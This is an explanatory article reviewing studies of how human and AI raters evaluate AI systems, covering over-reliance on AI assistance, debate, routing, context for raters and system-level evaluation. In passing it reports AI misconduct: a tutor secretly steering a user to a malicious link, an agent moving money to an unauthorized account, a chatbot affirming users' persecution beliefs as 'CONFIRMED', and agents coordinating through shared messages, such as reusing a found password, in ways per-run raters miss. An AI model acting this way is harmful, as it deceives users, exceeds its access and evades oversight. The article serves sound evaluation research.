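A bonus that doubled the hourly pay of raters who reached 80% accuracy did not solve the problem either. Without AI help, raters with a bonus did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), presumably because they tried harder. But with or without a bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters.

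Every display of AI help made raters slower, and search results alone took the longest. A developer who adopts the evidence display gets more accurate ratings but fewer of them per hour.

### From better raters to a better system

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with the evidence display, about six per sentence, to see how evidence would affect the whole system. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences. The majority vote was right on 84.5%, up 13.2 points from 71.3% in the earlier round without help. Only 14.6% of sentences go to people, so this gain adds 0.146 × 13.2 ≈ 1.9 points to the accuracy of the whole system. With rounding, that takes it from 89.3% to the published 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

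Those two points overstate how much the evidence helped. The researchers had opened the new round to everyone who had taken part before, and they ran no unassisted control group alongside it. When practised raters later worked without help, the system reached 90.3%, so practice alone could explain about half of the gain. In that later round, the evidence display no longer helped.

They also tried matching the display to the AI's confidence, with quoted evidence for the least certain sentences, verdicts and reasoning for the middle range, and the AI's own rating for the rest. The idea was that verdicts do less harm where the AI is usually right. Matching the display was no more accurate than using one display throughout, probably because the AI alone was already better than assisted people in the middle range.

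### Two opposed arguments

Safety researchers have discussed debate more than any other form of help. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Researchers hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, which would let a person pick the right answer even if they couldn't find it alone. Debate should also reduce over-reliance, because a rater who sees both cases has no single answer to copy.

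In the DeepMind experiment, showing raters two opposed fact-checks reduced over-reliance on the AI but did not produce better ratings. These raters were no worse than unassisted raters where the AI's main verdict was wrong, and no better where it was right. The results would look the same if raters had ignored the fact-checks. Jain and colleagues think they may have, since the display had twice as much text as any other. The researchers had also never trained the AI to argue for both sides, so this was a weak version of debate.

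Recchia and colleagues had 192 people on Prolific answer difficult two-choice questions after chatting freely with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse. Those who also read an argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the model alone. The arguments may have limited the loss of accuracy from adding a person, but people who read them still did no better than the model alone.

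According to Jain and colleagues, earlier debate studies found benefits mainly when the debaters knew something the judge did not, such as the contents of a text only they had read. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, the judge gained little, and extra rounds of argument did not help. Raters who can search the web are closer to the second situation, although a model may well know more than they can find in a few minutes.

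In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues replaced debate with research guidance. They hired 106 freelancers to judge answers by GPT-4 on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone saw the model's answer and could research it online. Half also got questions to look up, written by the same model. The answers to these questions should have shown whether the model's argument was sound. The guidance brought no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong.

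This suggests that access to evidence may not be enough. Raters in the DeepMind experiment saw quotes without a verdict, while the freelancers already knew the model's answer when they searched for evidence. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes, would explain the difference in results. That explanation suggests showing raters evidence before any verdict, or having them commit to an answer first.

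### Suggested answers and smaller questions

Xu and colleagues tested two other forms of help on the 122 items from their nine-source study where GPT-5-mini was least confident. With top-2 assistance, raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the 37.7% the AI scored alone.

Three details make this less impressive. By majority vote, accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%, or from 43 items to 47, and the AI got 46 right. The model that wrote the two suggestions was allowed to search the web and run code, while the AI rater apparently answered from memory, so the suggestions may have been based on better information than the AI rater's answers. On the full test set, routing with assisted raters scored 69.3%, the same as routing with unassisted ones.

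Most of the gain came from items that the AI had answered correctly. Raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on those items. On the others it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, and they report that raters adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong. But on the items the AI got wrong, raters did no worse with suggestions than without them, so there was no over-reliance by the DeepMind team's definition. A fairer description is that the suggestions didn't help raters correct the AI.

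After reading the items, the researchers concluded that a suggestion helps when checking it is easier than finding the answer from scratch. In a question about a long story, a suggested answer helped raters know what to look for. On tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, raters used a wrong suggestion as an excuse to stop working. They also tended to settle on the model's first suggestion when its second was correct.

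The other method, subtask delegation, has the AI split an item into smaller questions, about nine on average. The AI answers each one, and the rater sees all the questions with these answers but has to answer only those on which the AI's confidence is below 0.8, about a fifth. The AI then combines all the answers into a final one. Accuracy by majority vote was 29.5%, below the 35.2% of people without help, but the average conceals large differences:

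| Source of items | Items | People alone | Delegation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (FACTS Search) | 20 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| Questions on long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Three deception sources together | 17 | 52.9% | 0% | 82.4% |

Delegation suited factual questions that chain several lookups together, because a person can do each lookup separately. The gain on long stories is not evidence about human performance, because people had to answer only 0.5% of the smaller questions. The AI was effectively answering by itself and matched its unaided score.

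On the deception items, raters were supposed to judge whether an AI assistant's behavior was suspicious, but the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation. In one transcript, a tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click on a malicious link, and GPT-5-mini wrote ten questions about gardening, covering weeds, groundcover and how to keep cats away. In another, an agent moved money to an unauthorized account, and the model wrote 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all 14 confidently, so raters did not have to answer any. None of the questions for either transcript asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

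Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would get about half of them right, so a score of zero suggests that the combining step kept returning "not suspicious" or gave no usable answer. Seventeen items is a small sample, but the problem is general. If the AI decides which questions people answer, it can leave out the one that matters, and careful answers to the others will not make up for it. Xu and colleagues propose either prompting the AI to ask about the assistant's behavior or showing raters the full conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. The second idea seems safer because the rater can still see what the AI missed.

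### Deciding when to automate, assist or leave people alone

Economists have studied a different failure, in which people rely on the AI too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people on Prolific to judge whether statements from a fact-checking database were true. GPT-4o gave them only a probability that each statement was true, with no reasons or sources. When the AI was confident, people would have done better by copying it. They also put less effort into those statements, measured by the time they took and whether they looked anything up, but this did little harm. The main problem was that they overrated their own judgement, though they gave the AI's probability about the right weight.

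The researchers turned this into a method for designing the whole system. Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true.

1. Show people x on statements across the whole range and record V(x), the share they classify correctly at each value. This is the only human data the method needs.
2. Work out how accurate the AI would be alone, which is x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false". The better of the two is max{x, 1 − x}.
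3. Automate wherever max{x, 1 − x} is larger than V(x), and give people the rest.
4. For the statements that people get, compare their average accuracy when they see each x with V(x̄), where x̄ is the average of x over those statements. V(x̄) is the predicted accuracy of people who see no individual probabilities and know only how often such statements are true.

Suppose, for example, that people are right 88% of the time when they see x = 0.95. The AI alone would be right 95% of the time, so the developer should automate those ratings. If people are right 73% of the time at x = 0.3 and x = 0.7, where the AI alone would be right 70% of the time, the developer should send those statements to people. Suppose also that V(0.5) is 70%. With equal numbers of statements at 0.3 and 0.7, x̄ is 0.5, so people are right 73% of the time if they see the probabilities and 70% if they don't. Showing the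 probabilities is always at least as good as hiding them if V is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. If confident predictions made people very lazy, V could curve the other way, and it would be better to hide some predictions.

V turned out to be roughly convex, so the best policy was to automate the confident cases and show people the AI's probability on the uncertain ones. In a second experiment, the researchers tested five policies, and each result was within 1.6 percentage points of the method's prediction. But automating the confident cases and giving people no help on the rest did about as well as the best policy. When people had to decide every case, though, showing them the AI's probability made them significantly more accurate, and a simple three-level signal worked about as well as the exact number.

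This can be reconciled with the DeepMind result, where people trusted the AI too much. The harm in that study came on items where the AI was close to guessing, while the under-reaction here came on items where it was nearly certain. People who adjust too little to how confident the AI is would make both mistakes. Routing removes the confident items, and with them most of the harm from trusting the AI too little, so over-reliance is the bigger danger for a mixed rating system.

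The two experiments had conflicting results on whether help is worthwhile after routing. I think this is most likely because they gave raters different kinds of help. A rater learns almost nothing from a probability near 50%, but a relevant quote can be enough to answer the question even if the AI misread it.

Agarwal and colleagues' method cannot compare the two, because it assumes that a signal affects people's accuracy only through the probability it conveys. A developer could work around this by measuring a separate V for each display.

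The assumption also fails if people and the AI draw on the same information, because the AI's number then adds little to what people already know. In this experiment, human and AI judgements were only weakly correlated (0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones), but raters who consult a chatbot themselves would probably judge more like the AI.

Because V describes people and not the AI, the researchers could estimate the effect of a better model without new human data. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best policy then gave people a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements, and it was only negligibly more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI. The estimate depends on people responding to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

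### Raters who correct the AI's label

Many annotation projects skip these questions and have people correct labels that an AI has already filled in. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, examined this practice in an evaluation of 45 systems that answer questions with citations. Raters judged whether a cited passage gave a sentence full, partial or no support. They worked from scratch on 22 topics, and on 14 others they saw GPT-4o's label, without an explanation, and could change it.

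Raters working from scratch gave the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time, compared with 72% for raters who saw its label. Some of the difference may come from the topics, since no topic appeared in both conditions, but raters who saw the label also seem to have deferred to it on close calls while still objecting to blatant errors. Cases in which GPT-4o chose "partial support" and the person chose "no support" fell from 15.1% to 8.5%, while cases in which GPT-4o chose "full support" and the person chose "no support" hardly changed (5.9% and 6.3%).

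Higher agreement could mean that seeing the label made raters more careful or more compliant. To find out who was right when raters and GPT-4o disagreed, Thakur and colleagues had an independent person judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch. When the rater had worked from scratch, this person sided with the rater 31% of the time and with GPT-4o 51% of the time. When the rater had seen GPT-4o's label and overruled it, the figures were 37% and 52%. So if this single judge is reliable, even deliberate corrections were more often wrong than right. The researchers examined the errors and found that people missed supporting statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, which may explain the result.

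Having raters correct an AI's labels may still be a reasonable way to produce many acceptable labels quickly. But the corrected labels are unsuitable as a reference for evaluating the same AI, because the raters agreed with it partly because they saw its labels. For the same reason, people who check a random sample of the AI's confident ratings should give their own ratings before seeing the AI's.

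### Testing an assistant before adopting it

These experiments suggest a procedure for a developer who is considering a new display.

1. Fix the routing rule first and run the trial only on items that it sends to people. The DeepMind figures show why. Reasoning with verdicts gained 14.7 points where the AI was right and lost 16.5 where it was wrong. If these effects were the same on all 1,918 sentences, where the AI was right 87.7% of the time, the display would seem to add almost 11 points. On the routed sentences it added about 2.4.
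2. Get reference labels from experts who have not seen the AI's output.
3. Assign raters at random to the new display or to no help, and run both groups at the same time. The groups should have the same amount of practice, since practised raters gained nothing from the evidence display that had helped them before.
4. Collect enough ratings. Detecting a rise from 67% to 73% with 80% power takes about 900 independent ratings per group. In practice it takes more, because ratings by the same person or of the same item are not independent.
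5. Report accuracy separately for the items that the AI gets right and those it gets wrong, then weight the two by how common they are among the routed items. If the AI is right on a share p of them, the display helps only if p × (gain where the AI is right) is larger than (1 − p) × (loss where it is wrong).
6. Compare the assisted raters with the AI alone as well as with the control group, and record how long each rating takes. If assisted raters beat unassisted ones but not the AI, the developer should let the AI rate those items, unless there is another reason to keep a person involved.
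7. Read a sample of what raters saw, including items on which the AI was confident, and check that the question they were supposed to answer is still there.

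## Giving raters the context a judgement depends on

Displaying evidence well doesn't help a rater if the item leaves out something the judgement depends on. Suppose someone asks a chatbot "Is coffee good for you?" and the reply lists benefits such as antioxidants and mental alertness. That reply is reasonable for a healthy adult but poor for someone with high blood pressure, who needed a warning. A rater who sees only the question and the reply can't tell which of them asked.

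Questions like this are common. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, had GPT-4o sort 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to compare chatbots. It labeled 76% open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete, and some got more than one label. Many open-ended queries cause raters no trouble, so a stricter count is more useful. Three models agreed that 1,881 of the queries, just over half, needed more context.

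### Raters who have to imagine the user

When raters aren't given the facts a judgement depends on, they fill them in themselves. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then scored 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health problems from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. In an interview afterwards, one of them said that the same reply could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, so rating it meant imagining who would receive it. "But I might imagine a different person than you do," the psychiatrist added.

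Their scores agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies, ran from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight criteria, and anything below 0.40 usually counts as poor. It was lowest for boundaries, which is how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 on this criterion because few of them reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist wanted the reminder partly because nobody knows how isolated a user is or whom they can consult, and both affect the risk. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

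Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists have different clinical philosophies, which more training or discussion would not reconcile. The interviews support this. But the raters knew nothing about the patient beyond the message, so we can't tell how much of their disagreement came from different philosophies and how much from imagining different patients. Facts about the patient might have settled some of the disagreement, perhaps including part of the dispute over disclaimers.

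A developer could instead forbid raters from guessing. Under the rubric in *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional-support replies, AI raters must use only what the text states, never infer history or intent, and ignore how well the reply suits the situation. This should make ratings more consistent, and it is fine for describing replies, such as how much advice they contain, but it doesn't show whether a reply was good for the person who got it.

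### Attaching a context to the query

Malaviya and colleagues invent the missing context and show it to the raters. Their method has four steps.

1. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) decide whether a query needs context and, if so, write follow-up questions with a set of possible answers to each. For the coffee query, one question is whether the user has hypertension.
2. The researchers take one model's questions and keep those that all three models consider important. On average, about nine remain.
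3. GPT-4o picks one answer to each question, so that together the answers describe one plausible user.
4. Raters see the query, these answers and two replies. People first check each reply against each answer, and then choose the better reply or declare a tie.

People on Prolific who checked a sample of these contexts considered about 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic. Roughly a quarter of the questions therefore draw raters' attention to something most people would consider unimportant.

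The researchers compared three pairs of models under three conditions. Three people rated each of 100 queries per pair and condition, and five AI raters rated all 1,881 queries. Each cell below gives the percentages of queries won by the first and second models, and the rest are ties.

| Models | Raters | No context | Context for raters only | Context for raters and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
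| GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | AI | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | AI | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | AI | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

Malaviya and colleagues emphasize that context can flip the ranking of two models, as it did in their study. But only the middle condition isolates the effect on raters, because they see the context while the replies stay the same. In that condition, people preferred the same model as before in all three pairs, while the AI raters changed their preference in all three (in one case from a near tie). The human rankings flipped only when the models had also seen the context and written new replies. Those flips show that some models adapt to a user better than others, not that raters had misjudged the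 old replies. The human samples are also small, and GPT-4o's 40–49 deficit amounts to about seven queries.

Context also made raters agree more, as measured by the average share of raters who side with the majority on a query. When only the raters saw the context, this share rose by 3 to 5 points for people, which was not statistically significant, and by 8 to 11 points for AI raters, which was. Three people choosing at random between two replies would score 75% on this measure, or 63% if they picked "tie" as often as each reply. The human raters scored 66–71% without context and 71–75% with it, so with or without context they agreed little more than they would by chance.

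The share of raters' written reasons that referred to surface features such as style, tone and length also fell by 5 to 7 points, and more reasons concerned relevance or correctness. Some of this may be due to the checklist, since the raters without context had no list of points to check. The study can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the context, so a developer with a good rubric might gain less from adding context.

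People and AI raters use such a list differently. When both models and raters had the context, people declared more ties (14–20%, up from 4–11%), but the AI raters almost stopped declaring them (under 1%, down from 6–8%). An AI rater that counts satisfied requirements will nearly always find a difference, whereas a person may decide that both replies are good enough.

### The same advice for people in different circumstances

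The missing context matters most when a user could be harmed. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money, using questions anyone might ask. Professionals from both fields invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, each described by 14 facts such as income and debt. The researchers then had OpenAI's o3 score the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for one of these clients.

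Without a client profile, the replies scored about 5, which the scale defines as safe. For highly vulnerable clients, the same replies scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe. For clients of medium vulnerability, health advice scored about a point lower than it did without a profile, and financial advice scored about the same. For clients of low vulnerability, the replies scored 5 to 6, so the rating without a profile was, if anything, too cautious.

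The rater was an AI, o3, and Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check its scores against those of experts. Some scores rose when o3 saw a profile, so it didn't mark down every reply. But it may have marked down replies to anyone with a list of hardships, whether or not the advice would have hurt them. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, because the direction was the same for all three models and both subjects.

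In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the problem disappears when users mention their circumstances. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question and collected new replies. The scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. It made no significant difference whether the added facts were the ones professionals considered most relevant or the ones chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were similar, sharing on average 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance, so users seem willing to disclose the relevant facts, at least when a survey asks them. The experiment doesn't show whether the models made too little use of the facts they were given or the nine undisclosed facts still mattered.

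If the rater knows a fact that the chatbot didn't have, a low score measures the risk to the user, not a failure to use the available information. Developers should record which facts the rater and the chatbot each had, so they can tell whether the chatbot needs to use information better or ask for it, for example by asking about blood pressure before recommending coffee.

### Where raters can get the context

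In the experiments so far, researchers chose the context and supplied it in advance. For a reply from the middle of a conversation, they can also supply the earlier messages or a summary of them. In *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), 45% of a model's answers differed materially depending on whether it saw the whole conversation or only the last message (95% confidence interval 34–56%). The study measured answers rather than ratings, but if the right answer depends on earlier messages that often, a rater who sees only the last message will often judge the reply against the wrong request.

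In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) varied what crowdworkers saw when they rated movie recommendations from 40 conversations. Three people judged each reply's relevance (yes or no) and three judged its usefulness (on three levels). Those judging usefulness also saw the user's next message. The table gives agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa.

| Context besides the current exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
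|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request for a movie | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| The user's goal as stated by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Raters without context called more replies relevant, apparently giving the system the benefit of the doubt. Raters given a longer history agreed more on relevance but less on usefulness, where the history sometimes contradicted the user's next message. For example, a user might say they would watch a movie after earlier saying they had already seen it.

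Raters agreed most on both criteria when they saw the single line with the user's first request, which was also the quickest context to read. It probably worked because these users rarely changed what they wanted, so it is unlikely to be enough for a conversation that changes subject. Raters who all see the same line may also agree on the same wrong answer, and Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the actual users to check against. With 40 conversations, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

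Alternatively, raters can look for the context themselves. Searching the web helps with facts about the world but not about the user. Letting raters open earlier messages when they want them saves reading, but a rater who doesn't know that the user mentioned a heart condition has no reason to look. It would help to know what raters choose to open and what they miss, but research on this seems to be lacking, although tools for recording it exist. For *GISA* (2026), a set of research questions for AI assistants, a browser extension logged every search, click and time stamp, but the people it logged were writing reference answers, not rating.

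The most direct source of context is the user. Outside raters are an imperfect substitute. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) compared crowdworkers' opinions of a chatbot's messages with the feedback users gave during the conversation, and found that the crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. But a reply counted as disliked if at least one of three crowdworkers disliked it, which makes dislikes easier to match and likes harder. Asking users also has limits, because a person with high blood pressure may be delighted with the coffee reply, and some consequences appear only later.

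The last option is to let raters answer "cannot assess", as the DeepMind fact-checkers could. This takes almost no extra effort and shows the developer which items need more context. Siro's raters had no such option, which may be why they leaned towards positive ratings when they knew too little. AI raters may not use the option enough, though. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), AI raters listed the evidence for and against a claim and then gave a verdict, which could be that the evidence conflicted. When they wrongly took a side, their own lists usually contained evidence against it, though this was true in only 47% and 35% of cases for two open-weight models. A model that avoids saying that evidence conflicts will probably also avoid saying that it can't judge, though the two answers are not quite the same.

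### When context contradicts what an AI rater has learned

Context helps only if the rater uses it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI raters on classifying users' messages as safe or unsafe.

Explanations helped when they gave raters information they lacked. The researchers collected 194 messages with slang or events from after July 2024, close to the end of the models' training data. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. (F1 combines the share of unsafe messages that a rater catches with the share of the messages it flags that are unsafe.) Irrelevant explanations, taken from other messages, did little harm. On a second set of 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations brought no consistent benefit, probably because most of the models already knew the local terms. The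 raters kept the same verdict on over 70% of these items, but many of those verdicts were presumably right already.

The researchers then tried two new definitions of "unsafe". Under one, any mention of self-harm was safe and any sexual content was unsafe. Under the other, every mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, including the question "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" More than 15% of verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. Removing the original definition from the prompt barely affected accuracy, so the raters had probably been applying their own idea of safety from the start.

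The raters did understand the new definitions. When the researchers kept the same rules but asked for "class 1" or "class 2" without mentioning safety, the raters changed their verdicts more than twice as often, though still not often enough. A developer whose policy differs from that of the big AI companies could therefore try neutral labels, which take little effort. Alloula and colleagues warn that a rater that adapts more easily is also easier to mislead with false information.

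These results seem to conflict with the coffee and advice studies, in which AI raters responded strongly to context. This is probably because a model has no default answer to whether a stranger has high blood pressure, but a very firm one to what is unsafe. The difficult items combine facts about a person with a judgement about safety. For example, a reply about medication doses can be fine for a nurse and dangerous for a suicidal teenager. Alloula and colleagues cite earlier work in which common safety raters missed many cases that were unsafe for the user described in a profile. A developer can test for this with pairs of items that differ only in one fact that reverses the correct label, and count how often the rater's verdict also reverses.

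AI raters can also trust the context too much. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), AI raters checked whether documents were up to date. When given a record with gaps, they missed problems they had caught from the texts alone. When warned that the record was incomplete, three of the four raters caught most or all of these problems again, but their false alarms also returned to about the earlier level. They seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two for each item. The test had only 24 pairs, so this is suggestive at best.

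Showing an AI rater the conversation history can also bias its verdicts. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports earlier findings that a positive or negative slant in previous turns shifts AI raters' verdicts on an unchanged item, especially when the rater is unsure. A previous score for the same item pulls the new score towards it, so developers should remove earlier ratings from the history they show.

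### What context costs

More context takes longer to read. Crowdworkers in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) spent an average of 25 seconds comparing two replies with the conversation in view. At their pay of about $23 an hour, each judgement cost 16 cents, and the five judgements the researchers collected on each comparison cost 80 cents. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports about 500 hours of skilled work, worth roughly $24,500, to label a benchmark that includes coding runs of up to 180 turns. With Malaviya's checklist, a rater makes about 19 checks before choosing between two replies. Siro and colleagues say that short contexts save time, but they don't report how much.

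Privacy is a harder constraint, because a profile of a real person's income, debts and illnesses is sensitive, and a full conversation may be more so. Invented users avoid the problem, but researchers can't learn from them who actually asks for advice. Kempermann and colleagues suggest collecting conversations from volunteers, who may not be typical. They also point out that the EU's Digital Services Act could give approved researchers access to such data if its rules for the largest services come to cover chatbots. A simpler precaution is to give raters less information. Malaviya and colleagues keep only follow-up questions whose answers should change the reply, a rule that also protects privacy. Someone rating the coffee reply needs to know about the user's blood pressure but not their name or income.

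A summary reduces both problems, but the rater then relies on a model's account of the conversation. Siro's raters complained that GPT-4's summaries did not convey the user's emotions, and the researchers noticed that the model sometimes got the order of events wrong. They rejected any summary that left out more than a third of the movies in the conversation, which catches omissions but not slant. One of their sample summaries ends by saying that the user "shows interest in this recommendation", which gives the answer to anyone rating how useful that recommendation was. Summaries for raters should contain what the user said and asked for, in the user's own words where possible, and leave out how well the assistant did.

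### Testing whether raters need the context

Since giving raters context takes extra resources, a developer should find out whether it changes the ratings. Two raters who see exactly the same thing also disagree, so the developer needs to test whether ratings with and without context differ by more than that.

1. Draw a random sample of items and get at least four ratings of each, two from people who see the context and two from people who don't. Assign the raters at random, and don't let anyone rate an item both ways, since they can't forget what they have read.
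2. Calculate how often two raters disagree when neither sees the context (D₀), when both do (D₁), and when only one does (Dₓ).
3. Calculate the excess disagreement, Dₓ − (D₀ + D₁) / 2.

For yes-or-no ratings, let p be the chance that a rater approves an item without context, and q the chance with it. Two raters without context disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two with context with probability 2q(1 − q), and one rater of each kind with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third leaves (p − q)². So the excess is the squared shift in approval, averaged over items, and it is zero if context makes no difference, however much raters disagree for other reasons.

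Suppose two raters disagree on 20% of items when neither has the context, 16% when both do, and 30% when only one does. The last rate exceeds the average of the first two by 12 points, and the square root of 0.12 is about 0.35. Context therefore shifts the chance of approval by about 35 points on a typical item, which is too much to ignore. With 200 items, an excess of 12 points is clearly distinguishable from zero, but one of 3 points is not. For scores on a scale, the same formula works if the average squared difference between two scores replaces the disagreement rate.

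The developer should run the test separately for each criterion, because a shift that exceeds ordinary disagreement on one criterion could fall within it on another. In the advice study, o3's two-point drop was a third of the scale's range. The strictest and most lenient psychiatrists differed by 14% of their scale's range on average, but by 42% on boundaries.

The evaluation should also separate results by user group. Adding context raised some scores for people of low vulnerability and lowered those for people of high vulnerability, so the average score can hide changes that matter to both groups.

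For AI raters, repeated runs of the model replace different people, and a third group of runs should see context from another item. If the wrong context shifts ratings as much as the right context does, the rater is reacting to the presence of extra text rather than its content.

A large excess shows that context changes ratings, but not whether it improves them. To find out, the developer needs experts who know the full circumstances to label some of the items on which the two groups differ most. If nearly all of those items come from one area, such as health advice, raters need the extra context only in that area.

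## Judging a whole system from ratings of its parts

A rater with the right context can judge a single reply well. But a developer about to release an assistant needs to know how it behaves over thousands of steps, millions of conversations and months of use. Averaging good ratings of single replies isn't enough to show this, because errors compound, serious failures are rare, harm can build up slowly and AI agents can influence each other.

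### Four ways that good parts make a bad whole

Suppose raters find 99% of an agent's steps acceptable, and a run takes 100 steps. If bad steps occur independently, the probability that a run has no bad steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 90% of runs to have no bad steps, about 99.9% of steps would need to be acceptable.

The share of clean runs, those with no bad steps, depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. When 99% of the steps in a set of 100-step runs are good, that share can be anywhere from 0%, if every run has exactly one bad step, to 99%, if all the bad steps fall in the same 1% of runs. The developer therefore has to count clean runs directly. Rater errors also accumulate over a run, so an AI rater that wrongly flags 1% of good steps, independently, will flag about 63% of clean 100-step runs.

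A sample of conversations can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 1,300, about 46% of random samples of 1,000 conversations will contain no example of it, and a developer who rates one of those samples could honestly report a perfect score.

Harm can also build up over turns that each look fine. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks, over 12 messages about a relationship, whether to text someone, what to say, whether the message was okay and how long to wait before replying. A rater would probably accept each answer, and would have to read the whole conversation to see that the user has handed every decision to the AI.

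Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (*Affective AI Safety*, 2026) argue that in such cases a rater may not be able to flag any single output as wrong. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) add that tests of single sessions give too little weight to regret, entrenched beliefs and gradual over-reliance. Both position papers draw partly on reported cases, such as families' accounts of weeks of growing reliance on a chatbot. The argument is stronger for dependence than for delusions. In some of the worst conversations that Sharma and colleagues found, the AI answered users' claims of persecution with "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain", and someone rating each message separately could have caught these replies.

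Finally, agents can affect one another. In August 2026 METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, reported on agents that had coordinated through shared messages. Someone who rates each run separately could miss this coordination. For example, if one agent posts a password it has come across and another uses it, the first run contains a routine message and the second a successful login. To see the problem, a rater needs the shared messages and the runs of every agent that read them.

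### Measuring disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and McCain did this study at Anthropic, which develops Claude. With two outside researchers, they tried to measure how often conversations with Claude could undermine people's control over their own lives. They call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Losing a skill is not disempowering in itself under this definition, so people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS are not disempowered.

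A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could have one of these effects. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and understanding of their own health. This gives the doctor the potential to disempower the patient, but most doctors don't. The researchers distinguish three kinds:

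- Reality distortion potential, where the AI could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory.
- Value judgement distortion potential, where the user leaves moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking it whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential, where the user leaves personal decisions or actions to the AI, for example by sending a partner messages that it wrote.

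They also rated four "amplifying factors" that may make harm more likely without being harmful themselves. These are treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

The ratings came from a pipeline of Claude models.

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from one week in December 2025. It discarded those with no apparent relevance, such as pure coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7%.
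2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on all seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for "actualized" disempowerment, meaning signs that the harm had happened. Examples are a user who regrets sending a message that the AI wrote, or one who acts on a false belief.
3. Opus summarized what the user and the AI had done.
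4. Software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group, so the researchers could study the patterns without reading anyone's conversation.

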